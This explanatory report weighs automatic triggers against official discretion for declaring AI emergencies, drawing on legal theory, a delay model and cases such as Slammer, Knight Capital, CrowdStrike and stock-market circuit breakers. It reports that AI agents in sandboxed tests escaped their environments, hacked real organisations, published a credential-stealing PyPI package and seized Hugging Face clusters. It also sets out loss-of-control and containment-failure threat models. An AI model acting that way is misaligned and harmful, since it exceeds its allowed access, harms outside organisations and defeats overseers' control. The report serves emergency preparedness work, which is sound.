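# Automatic triggers and official discretion in declaring AI and other technology emergencies

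## What declaring an emergency does, and the two ways of deciding it

An emergency declaration is a formal act that unlocks special powers, duties or measures for a limited time. Governments declare emergencies for hurricanes, epidemics and terrorist attacks, and researchers and policy institutes now ask how a declaration should work for artificial intelligence (AI). *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as causing at least dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, a scale consistent with California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and with the top tier of China's natural-disaster relief plan. It describes two ways a catastrophe could happen: an AI system gives malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or its makers lose control of it, meaning that it acts in ways its developer or operator did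 not intend or cannot stop.

Before anyone can use special measures, they have to be activated. A rule written beforehand can activate them automatically, as when a stock exchange halts trading after prices fall by a set amount, or an official can activate them after judging the situation at the time.

### What a declaration changes

Declaring an emergency most obviously changes the government's legal powers. In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 leaves the president broad discretion to declare a national emergency. Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that a declaration unlocks standby powers in 137 provisions of federal law. Some let the president shut down or take over communications facilities, freeze assets without a judge's approval, or control domestic transport. The Brennan Center, the law and policy institute where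 Goitein works, counts 13 more provisions that apply only when Congress declares the emergency.

State governors have their own emergency powers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that legislators wrote many state emergency statutes with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but defined disasters broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. An AI incident could qualify, and a governor might then suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement or commandeer private property.

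These powers impose duties on everyone else, such as staying off the roads or handing over a building. Some emergency duties apply without a declaration. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from outside AI. Governments must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any case of smallpox. European financial firms face numerical tests for reporting a computer failure, including whether it affected more than 100,000 clients or caused more than 24 hours of disruption.

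A declaration can also release money and other resources. President Trump declared a national emergency in February 2019 to obtain funds for a border wall that Congress had expressly refused him. Hospitals, companies and foreign governments also learn from a declaration that the authorities regard the situation as exceptional, and many will change their behaviour before anyone uses a new power. This public signal loses force if officials send it often or for poor reasons.

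A declaration gives an official only the powers that a legislature has attached to it. When Trump said that he would declare a national emergency to keep control of the police in Washington, D.C., Goitein replied that none of the 137 powers gives a president any authority over that force. Time limits on emergencies are not automatic either. A 1945 Michigan law let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely until the state's Supreme Court struck it down during the COVID-19 pandemic. It was not until 2021 that Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

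### Detecting, declaring and acting

People often treat three separate steps as one. Detecting an incident means finding out that something has gone wrong. Declaring an emergency means changing the legal or institutional situation in response. Carrying out a measure means taking practical action, such as cutting a data centre's network connection.

Each can happen without the others. An operator may detect a misbehaving AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) and switch it off within a minute under its ordinary authority over its own machines. A president may declare an emergency and use none of the powers. Goitein also lists powers that US presidents can use with no declaration. The Insurrection Act lets them deploy troops at home, and in wartime the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets them detain and deport people born in enemy countries. She counts both as emergency powers because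 they confer extraordinary authority for extraordinary circumstances.

The literature on AI incidents separates the steps in a similar way but covers the legal one in less detail. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the work into detection, verification, response and recovery. In the response stage, responders first contain the system by attacking what it needs to run, such as computing, networks and power, and then remove the threat before they relax the containment. Declaration is not one of the stages, but in practice it falls between verification and response whenever the response needs authority that nobody normally holds, such as the authority to shut down someone else's network.

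That middle step is poorly defined for AI. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists weaknesses in detection, escalation and containment separately, and under escalation it finds no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Better monitoring would not fill this gap, because a laboratory could know exactly what its system was doing and still have no agreed point at which to treat it as an emergency.

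### Automatic triggers, discretionary declarations and hybrids

An automatic trigger is a rule fixed in advance that starts a measure when a condition is met, without anyone deciding at the time. A household circuit breaker, for example, cuts the circuit when the current passes a set level, whether or not anyone at home wants it to. The value or event that sets off a trigger is its threshold.

A discretionary declaration takes effect only if an official judges it warranted. For example, a head teacher may look at the snow and decide to close the school. Forecasts and guidance may inform the decision, but no particular depth of snow closes the school automatically.

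In a hybrid design, a rule makes some of the decisions and a person makes the rest. In many office buildings, smoke sets off the alarm and everybody leaves, and then a fire officer decides when they may go back in. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Automated monitors watch for signs such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents, and their responses range from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. Each halt triggers an analysis of the anomaly, and full operation resumes only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

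An official can also act first, with a rule limiting the act. Under the Cato Institute's proposal, a governor could declare an AI emergency only on objective, verifiable findings, and the declaration would lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratified it.

Gruetzemacher chooses the method by type of incident. For accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise, he wants automatic interruptions that are set up in advance and easy to reset, because breaking the link between the systems stops the trouble. For adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally works against human control, he wants deliberate, authorised escalation, because an intelligent opponent adapts to each countermeasure. The reasoning is plausible, but it depends heavily on verifying which type of incident is under way, which his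 framework does not cover and responders may be unable to do in the first hour.

### What it costs to draw the line in advance

Legal theorists have long compared rules with standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule. "Do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard, and a court works out what it required after somebody has driven. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as one about when to gather the information needed to decide what conduct is right. A lawmaker who writes a rule does this work at the start. A standard takes less work to draft, but drivers and judges must work out what it means each time they apply it.

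The comparison therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose that a rule takes 100 units of effort to write and 1 to apply, while a standard takes 20 to write and 9 to apply (the figures are invented). The totals are equal at ten cases, and beyond that the rule takes less effort. Emergencies of any one kind are rare, so this calculation favours leaving them to judgement. But Kaplow was writing about ordinary law, where the main drawback of a slow judgement is the effort it takes. In an emergency, harm also builds up while the official deliberates. If each delay causes damage equivalent to 200 units of effort, the rule is the better choice even if it is used only once.

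Rules also cover too much and too little. A speed limit penalises the careful driver on an empty road and permits 50 miles an hour in fog, because speed is only a rough measure of danger. In AI law, Gomez and colleagues describe SB 53's reporting thresholds as including death or serious injury to more than 50 people and more than $1 billion in property damage. They give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would meet neither threshold. A rule can also be too broad. A monitor that halts AI agents when their transactions surge could halt them during a successful product launch.

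Kaplow separates when lawmakers give a law its content from how simple or detailed the law is. A very detailed rule may fit better than a crude standard. A trigger's bad fit therefore depends partly on how much effort its drafters were willing to put in. Adding conditions will improve the fit but make the trigger harder to write, check and apply.

### Why an official may not keep to the plan

A government could avoid that drafting by announcing what it intends to do in an emergency and trusting a sensible official to do it. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* why this can fail even if the official is honest, competent and fully informed.

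Their example is a flood plain. Society is better off if nobody builds there, but if people do build, it is better off protecting the houses than letting them flood. The government announces that it will build no dams or levees. Each prospective builder can see that once enough houses stand, the government will find protection worth the cost. So people build the houses, and the government then builds the levees. Nobody acts foolishly, and at each moment the government does what is best from that moment on.

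The general argument has the same structure. People act today partly on what they expect the government to do later. When the time comes, an official choosing the best policy takes those past actions as fixed, and so leaves out the effect that the expected policy had on them. Choosing afresh each time matches the best overall plan only if that effect is zero or makes no difference to welfare. Kydland and Prescott say the case against discretion is not that policymakers are "stupid or evil".

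To apply this argument to AI, suppose a government announces that it will shut down any AI service whose agents escape their operator's control. When an agent escapes, hospitals and banks depend on the service, and an immediate shutdown looks worse than a hurried repair, so a well-meaning official makes an exception. Developers who expected the exception have already spent less on containment, and their customers have built no backup. An automatic trigger takes away the official's chance to make an exception, as long as nobody can easily disable it.

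Kydland and Prescott's argument has two limits here. They had economic policy in mind, where governments act repeatedly and the public learns what to expect, whereas a first AI emergency would have no track record behind it. They also suggest making policy rules slow to change, for instance through a two-year delay, "in all but emergency situations". That exception is sensible for inflation or tax policy, but it would remove nearly all of the force of a rule on emergency powers, since whoever decides that an emergency exists also decides whether the rule still binds.

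One of their recommendations holds despite both objections. They prefer simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. A published threshold has this advantage even if an official makes the final decision, because everyone can see when the official declines to act after the threshold is crossed.

### Events that nobody listed

The strongest reply in favor of discretion is that a list of triggers leaves out the cases for which people most need emergency powers. As Goitein describes the standard justification for these powers, emergencies are sudden and unexpected, so existing law may not be enough and a legislature may be too slow to fill the gap. If drafters could have described an event beforehand, they could have dealt with it in ordinary legislation.

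For AI, Gomez and colleagues wrote eight escalation criteria and tested them against ten incidents. They found that a trigger depends on agreed definitions of harm, which depend on data that somebody holds. Without a definition, nobody can score the harm, so it cannot cross a threshold. Existing rules therefore tend to cover the kinds of damage that regulators already know how to count.

A defender of rules can answer that a trigger need not name causes. A household circuit breaker trips on excess current and a market halt on falling prices, whatever the cause. This answers part of the objection, because a trigger that measures effects can catch an emergency with an unforeseen cause. But it will miss an unforeseen kind of effect, and it will act too late if the effect becomes measurable only after the damage is done. The remaining disagreement is about whether an AI emergency would show up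 early enough in quantities that someone already tracks.

Governments can prepare for an emergency before choosing between automatic triggers and official discretion. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements for AI crises, because decision-makers will have little time and should not be negotiating from scratch. A government can draft its response in advance, including who calls whom and which systems go offline, and still leave a person to judge when to use it.

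### Gaming, false activation and paralysis

Gaming means changing behaviour or data so that a trigger acts, or does not act, to someone's advantage. Automatic triggers look more exposed to this than official discretion, because a published threshold gives everyone a fixed number to aim at. A company can keep a reported figure just below the line, and an attacker can push a rival's figure above it. A trigger's wording may also leave room for gaming. Gomez and colleagues observe that SB 53 is framed around "a single incident" and has no provision for adding related incidents together, so a string of smaller failures could stay under the threshold. Officials can still be lobbied or selectively briefed.

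A false activation is a trigger or declaration without an emergency. Automatic triggers can cause one by responding to a misleading measurement, but the American record suggests that official discretion can cause them too. Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, against 11 in President Biden's four years, and Goitein judges that none of the nine was a necessary response to a true emergency. She is a committed critic, but her examples carry weight. One declaration cited an energy shortage while the United States was, by her account, the world's largest exporter of oil and natural gas. An official who can declare at will can also declare for convenience. This differs from the problem Kydland and Prescott described, in which the official wanted only what the public wanted.

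Paralysis is failure to decide in time although the warning signs are known. Discretion is clearly more prone to it than a rule, because the official must accept certain and visible harm today, such as hospitals losing a service they rely on, to prevent a harm that may never come, and waiting for one more report always looks reasonable. A rule takes effect without that decision. It can still produce a missed emergency, a real emergency in which no trigger acts and no one makes a declaration in time, if the danger doesn't affect the quantity the rule measures. People also have to maintain the trigger, and they can delay fixing a bad threshold or can switch the mechanism off after one embarrassing false activation.

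## Working out whether there is time for a person to decide

An official decides more slowly than an automatic trigger. The delay does little harm if an emergency grows over months, but may allow nearly all the damage to happen if it grows over minutes. Whoever designs the declaration can estimate in advance which kind of emergency to expect, using the time the whole response takes and the speed at which harm grows in the meantime.

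### Three delays and a doubling time

The detection delay runs from the start of the harm until a warning reaches a person or rule with the power to act. The decision delay runs from that warning to the decision. The execution delay runs from the decision until the measure takes effect, for instance when a data centre's network link goes down.

An automatic trigger removes only the time a person takes to decide. It cannot act until its instruments detect the problem, and engineers may still need hours afterwards to isolate a network.

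Suppose that harm doubles every d hours and that the three delays add up to T hours. Harm then grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) before the measure takes effect. Take an invented incident in which harm doubles every 6 hours, detection takes 12 hours, convening advisers and deciding takes 8, and execution takes 2. T is 22, which leaves room for about 3.7 doublings, so harm grows about 12.7 times. If a rule decides instantly, T falls to 14 and harm grows about 5 times. Other changes to the same response give these results:

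| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Execution | Growth in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official convenes advisers | 12 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours | 12.7 times |
| Automatic trigger | 12 hours | none | 2 hours | 5.0 times |
| Official on call decides alone | 12 hours | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 5.2 times |
| Official convenes advisers, faster detection | 4 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours | 5.0 times |
| Automatic trigger, faster detection | 4 hours | none | 2 hours | 2.0 times |

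Saving eight hours on detection helps exactly as much as saving eight hours on the decision. The official on call does almost as well as the trigger, because 15 minutes is a small part of a 6-hour doubling time. If a person takes t hours to decide and the doubling time is d hours, the emergency will be 2^(t/d) times as large as it would have been with a trigger. That factor is 2.5 for the official with advisers and only 1.03 for the official on call. So when a committee is too slow, it may be enough to give one person the authority in advance instead of using an automatic rule, provided that person can be reached.

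Automating the decision gains little when detection is the slow part. If detection takes 48 hours, harm grows by a factor of about 813 with the advisers and about 323 with the trigger. Harm is still about 2.5 times greater with the advisers, but both outcomes are disasters. Often the harm will have spread as far as it can before anyone receives a warning, in which case the trigger prevents no harm.

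By the same formula, a government that will accept growth by a factor of at most M has d × log₂(M) hours for the whole response. In the example, eightfold growth is three doublings, or 18 hours. Detection and execution take 14 of those hours, which leaves the official 4 to decide. If the government will accept only fourfold growth, it has 12 hours. Detection alone takes that long, so neither an official nor a rule can meet the limit.

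### Failures that ended before a committee could have met

Just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, began to spread among computers running Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed its progress in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), using the traffic it sent to monitored and unused parts of the internet. It infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and at least 75,000 in all. It carried no malicious instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing cancelled flights and cash-machine failures, among other side effects.

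A companion report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), puts the early doubling time at 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in a little over two minutes. Many network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which is fast for people, but Moore and colleagues found that this did nothing to limit the spread. The formula can't be applied to the whole hour because it holds only while the harm has room to grow. The worm ran short of network capacity after about three minutes, and of victims soon afterwards.

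Slammer's predecessor, Code Red, infected more than 359,000 machines on one day in July 2001, but it doubled only every 37 minutes. It would have roughly tripled during a one-hour response, leaving some machines still to protect. A one-hour response was useless against Slammer, and Moore and colleagues concluded that only automated defences could work at such speeds.

Whether an automatic trigger is justified also depends on how much harm its response would do. Blocking the channel Slammer used did little harm because little important traffic needed it. Had the worm used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking could have done more damage than the worm. Even when an event moves too fast for a person to decide, the automatic measure may still be a bad choice. Administrators also had time to decide to protect their machines before Slammer appeared, because a researcher had found the flaw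 in July 2002 and Microsoft had already issued a repair.

In the Knight Capital trading error, by contrast, people were watching as it happened. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute on average. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and that the obsolete code left on it kept sending orders after the customers' requests had been filled. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

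From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the flow of orders. The monitoring tool did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

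Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing the problem while the system was still connected to the market. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the old code run on those as well. Although Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, the SEC faulted it for having no automatic stop tied to its capital limits and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A person at Knight with instructions to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards could probably have prevented much of the loss. An outside official could not have, because they would have had to learn of the problem, understand it and reach the firm within those 45 minutes.

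On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its security software. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and reversed it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, though many of them ran critical services.

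This harm did not double, since only computers that were online and received the update in those 78 minutes crashed. The reversal spared computers that connected later but did not repair those that had already crashed. Technicians had to apply the workaround by hand on each computer unless their organisation could automate the job, as TechRadar reported in *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July. A faster decision could have directly shortened only the 78 minutes it took to stop the fault, not the roughly ten days it took to repair the damage.

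CrowdStrike promised more testing and slower releases, in which an update goes to a small group first and then to larger ones while engineers watch for trouble. Slowing the harm gives people more time to act. If the first stage had covered 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, and engineers had checked it before continuing, the fault would have hit about 85,000 computers. AI developers could similarly release a new agent to a few customers first, which can leave time for a human decision where a full release would not.

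A government committee that needed two hours to convene would have met after Slammer had finished spreading, after Knight had stopped trading and after CrowdStrike had withdrawn its update. It could still have helped with recovery, which made up most of the work in the CrowdStrike case.

### Noticing what AI agents have done

Recent evidence suggests that detection is the slow part for AI agents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests its models' hacking ability in exercises that should be sealed off from the internet, but a misconfiguration left some of them connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found six in which the models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

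The earliest of these incidents dated from April 2026. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It took at least twelve weeks to detect the earliest incident but less than a day to decide to stop the tests. A trigger that halted the tests the instant someone recognised the problem would have stopped them only a few hours sooner. Anthropic began the review only because OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its models had escaped a test environment. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed anything.

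In one of the incidents, a model published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic security checks removed it, which was the only quick response in the affair. By then, the package had sent out the credentials of a security company that owned one of the systems, and the model used them to get further into the company's network. This is Anthropic's own account, although the company was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

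AI agents can do a great deal before people notice them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of several computing clusters in under 13 hours during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not recognise the attack as its own agents' work until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

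Security companies report a similar gap for intrusions of every kind, not only those by AI agents. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer they entered to a second, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time for one group of intruders to hand its access to another fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, and attributes the fall to groups that now work together directly instead of trading access on underground markets. But intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11, according to *M-Trends 2026* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-investigation business.

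These companies sell security services and draw on different sets of cases, so a ratio of their figures would be misleading. CrowdStrike also reported an 89 per cent rise in attacks by adversaries using AI, but a rise in the number of attacks does not show that AI made each one faster. The gap between minutes to spread and days to notice is still so large that it would remain even with considerable error in either figure.

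In July 2025, RAND gave some of the reasons loss of control is hard to notice. Researchers do not agree on which AI capabilities could lead to it or which warning signs are best. Detection depends on developers testing their own models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with limited checking by outsiders. A model may behave differently under test than in use, and people can modify and run open-source models where nobody is monitoring. Anthropic's disclosure a year later added a case in which the safety tests meant to give early warning caused the harm.

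For a government, the detection delay also includes the time between the developer noticing a danger and the government hearing about it. RAND recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose risks, and both measures could shorten this time. RAND also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Slower detection can also lengthen the execution delay, because there is more to shut down. Adding the three delays as fixed numbers will then understate the harm from slow detection.

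These are reasons to spend on monitoring before automatic decisions, at least for incidents like Anthropic's. The priority would change if monitoring improved, because once a developer could spot a misbehaving agent within ten minutes, an eight-hour decision would account for nearly all of the delay.

### Harm that does not double

Some AI harms grow at a steady rate, as when a faulty system gives the same number of people bad advice each day. The total harm is then the rate multiplied by T, so each delay adds harm in proportion to its length. With the delays in the invented example, an automatic trigger would avoid 8 of the 22 hours of harm, or 36 per cent. If detection took 48 hours, it would avoid only 14 per cent.

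Other harms happen all at once, so they have no doubling time. Someone who steals a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work, needs to copy them only once, and no later measure can reliably recover them. The designer should check whether all three delays fit between the first usable warning and the irreversible act. If they don't, standing restrictions on access have to be in place before any warning.

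The case for letting a person decide is stronger when harm grows slowly. Harm that doubles every six months grows by only about 12 per cent during a month of consultation. But each further month of waiting also seems to add little harm, and after two years the harm has grown sixteenfold. A deadline for the official's decision would guard against repeated delay better than an automatic trigger chosen for its speed.

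Even when harm grows by doubling, responders may not know how quickly it doubles. Early in an incident they have only a few sightings, some of them wrong, and an increase in sightings may reflect better searching. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over the same period. If harm in the invented example doubled every 3 hours instead of every 6, it would grow about 161 times during the 22-hour response instead of 12.7. A designer should therefore run the calculation with both the likeliest doubling time and the shortest one the evidence allows. If the official has time to decide in both cases, the speed of the harm is not a reason to automate the decision.

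## Letting a rule decide: stock-market circuit breakers

A stock-market circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading to give investors time to find out what has happened and to reduce panic selling. American exchanges have had one since 1988. In its first 33 years it stopped the whole market on only five days, but the exchanges rewrote it several times.

### How the American market-wide rule works

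The rule stops trading in every US-listed share and share option at once. It compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, with its previous day's closing value. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by representatives of the exchanges with advisers from large trading firms, sets out the steps. Each morning a central system that gathers prices from all the exchanges calculates three levels, 7, 13 and 20 per cent below the previous day's close. If the index closed at 5,000, the levels are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. The system checks the index every second from 9:30, when regular trading opens.

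A fall of 7 per cent halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent halts it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. Each can happen only once a day, so prices that hover around the 7 per cent level cannot stop the market repeatedly. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market until the next trading day.

When the index crosses a level, the system sends a message to the exchanges, and each exchange halts the shares it lists. After 15 minutes, the listing exchange holds an auction for each share to match the waiting buy and sell orders. Other exchanges resume trading in the share only after the listing exchange has reopened it. Nobody has to judge whether investors have calmed down, whereas the halts proposed for markets of AI agents would last until someone had classified the problem.

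The Working Group considered tying the rule to something that people trade directly, such as a fund that holds all 500 shares. It kept the index because a burst of orders can push a single product away from its proper value. On 21 December 2020, for example, the best-known fund of this kind jumped from about $365 to $378 and fell back in less than a second. However, only one company calculates the index. Although it does so in three data centres, the group called this arrangement a single point of failure and asked for an independent body to calculate the index as well.

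### Price bands for single shares

A single share can collapse while the index barely moves. A separate rule, limit up-limit down, sets a price band around each share to limit both rises and falls. The SEC approved it on 31 May 2012, after a simpler trial version that began in June 2010.

The band is centred on the share's average price over the previous five minutes. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists the widths. For shares that cost more than $3, the band extends 5 per cent each way for the largest companies and the most active funds, and 10 per cent for the rest. For shares between $0.75 and $3, it extends 20 per cent. Nobody can trade outside the band. If the market in a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes.

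A large company's share that has averaged $100 can therefore trade between $95 and $105. Because the band moves with the average, a share could lose a third of its value over an afternoon without triggering a pause if it fell slowly enough. The market-wide rule uses a fixed reference price, so it counts the whole day's fall, however slowly it happens.

### What forced each revision

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that the disorder had stopped trading in places, and that it was "far better to design and implement coherent, coordinated circuit breaker mechanisms in advance". The task force was comparing a planned halt with a chaotic one, rather than with trading that continued smoothly.

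The exchanges set the first thresholds in Dow points, so as share prices rose, each threshold represented a smaller percentage fall. They raised the thresholds in January 1997, but the new ones still represented smaller percentage falls than the originals had in 1988.

On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.54 per cent, reaching the first threshold for a halt. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06. Prices then fell quickly to the second threshold, and the market closed for the day at 3:30. SEC staff found that the Dow had fallen by as large a percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945, and saw little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. Many in the industry also suspected that the two thresholds were too close together and that the prospect of an early close had encouraged people to sell. The next April the exchanges replaced the point thresholds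 with percentages and set the first at 10 per cent.

That threshold proved too high in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow dropped about 9 per cent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes, while some shares briefly traded for a penny. No market-wide halt took place, and even a fall of 10 per cent would not have caused one, because the rule then allowed no first-level halt after 2:30. An automatic safeguard at the exchange that trades futures on the index did pause one important contract for five seconds at about 2:45.

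| Approved | Falls that halt trading | Length of halts | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (then 12 and 19 per cent) | 1 hour, 2 hours | Crash of October 1987 |
| 1996–97 | 350 and 550 points (about 5.4 and 8.5 per cent) | 30 minutes, 1 hour | Faster trading systems and higher share prices |
| April 1998 | 10, 20 and 30 per cent on the Dow | 1 hour, 2 hours, rest of day (shorter in the afternoon) | Halts of 27 October 1997 |
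| 2012 | 7, 13 and 20 per cent on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of day | Flash crash of May 2010 |

The exchanges moved from wide thresholds to narrow ones, back to wide ones and then to intermediate ones, each time correcting the most recent mistake. Nobody derived the 7 per cent figure from a theory of when markets break down, and the Working Group admits that "surgical precision" is impossible.

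### More than a thousand pauses in one morning

Limit up-limit down had its hardest test on 24 August 2015, during a worldwide fall in share prices. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the most heavily traded fund tracking the S&P 500 was down more than 5 per cent before the market opened. The index never fell the 7 per cent needed to halt the whole market, but the price bands for individual securities caused 1,278 trading pauses.

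Most of these pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares or other assets that trade like a single share. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all 1,278 pauses to 327 such products. But according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, an SEC commissioner cited an estimate of more than 1,000 fund halts, about 85 per cent of the day's total. The 1,278 figure therefore probably covers both funds and ordinary shares.

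The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said that some funds had traded far below the value of their assets. Traders normally prevent this by buying the fund when it is cheap and selling its holdings, but they cannot do so while trading in either has stopped. Each pause followed its rule correctly, but the rule applied to one security at a time, and the securities depended on each other. The Trade reported that the SEC study concluded that opening procedures and trading regulations had made the morning's volatility worse.

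### Four halts in March 2020

The current market-wide rule first halted trading in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. It did so on four days that month, each time at the 7 per cent level.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.01 per cent | −7.6 per cent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.58 per cent | −9.5 per cent |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.18 per cent | −12 per cent |
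| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.83 per cent | −5.2 per cent |

The rule worked mechanically. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But people were still involved. The futures exchange in Chicago did not receive the automatic message, so its staff waited to hear of the halt on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. They were about a minute late, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the central record after the halts had begun, mostly under rules they had already published for obvious errors.

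On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, before most of its 500 shares had completed their opening auctions. After the first halt, some experts advising the exchanges had doubted whether it made sense to stop the market so early in the day. They considered starting the rule at 9:45 or setting a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes. After several more halts they decided to keep the rule unchanged, because traders had learned how it worked and a more complicated rule would have brought new risks.

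Index futures had their own trigger, a 5 per cent limit on overnight moves. On three of the four mornings they had already reached it, so traders could not tell from the futures price whether shares were about to open 5 per cent down or 10. The futures exchange has since widened the limit to 7 per cent, and it now reopens its contracts five minutes before shares resume trading so that investors have a price to go by.

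The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm, mainly because prices fluctuated less after the reopening auctions. The halts may have had that effect, but nobody knows what prices would have done without them, and the group consisted of exchanges and firms judging a rule they had helped to write. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices approached the threshold that month and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

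Whether the four March 2020 halts were false activations depends on what the rule is for. If it is meant to give people a pause after a frightening fall, all four halts served that purpose. After 1997, SEC staff wanted halts only for declines that threatened to exhaust the supply of buyers, and by that stricter standard the case for the March 2020 halts is much weaker.

### China withdraws its breaker after four days

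China's regulator introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock market. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index crossed both thresholds, reaching the second seven minutes after the first halt. It crossed both again on 7 January, when the market reopened at 9:57 and hit the 7 per cent threshold three minutes later (Liu, 2023). That session lasted half an hour, half of it taken up by the halt. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

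China's thresholds were close to the ones that American exchanges had abandoned in 1998. By October 1997 the American rule halted trading after a fall of about 4.5 per cent, and a fall of about 7 per cent late in the day closed the market. As in China, prices fell quickly from the first threshold to the second. In both countries investors returned from a short halt knowing that a slightly larger fall would stop them selling until the next day.

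But the Chinese market was also falling for other reasons, and it is normally more volatile than the American one, so a 5 per cent threshold would have produced frequent halts there even if nobody had reacted to it. Blaming the rule itself requires an explanation of how the prospect of a halt can move prices.

### Why investors sell before a halt

The magnet effect is the tendency of a known halt threshold to draw prices towards it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows how it can arise among investors who behave sensibly. The paper's model has one share, one safe bond and two groups of investors, who disagree about how fast the share's final payout will grow. One group correctly believes that the growth rate is μ, while the other believes it is μ + δ, where δ rises after good news and falls after bad news. Whichever group is more optimistic at the time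 borrows to buy more of the share.

Without a breaker, the price is an average of what the two groups think the share is worth, weighted by each group's portion of total wealth. Suppose, for illustration, that the optimists value it at $110 and the pessimists at $90. If the optimists hold 80 per cent of the wealth, the price is 0.8 × $110 + 0.2 × $90 = $106.

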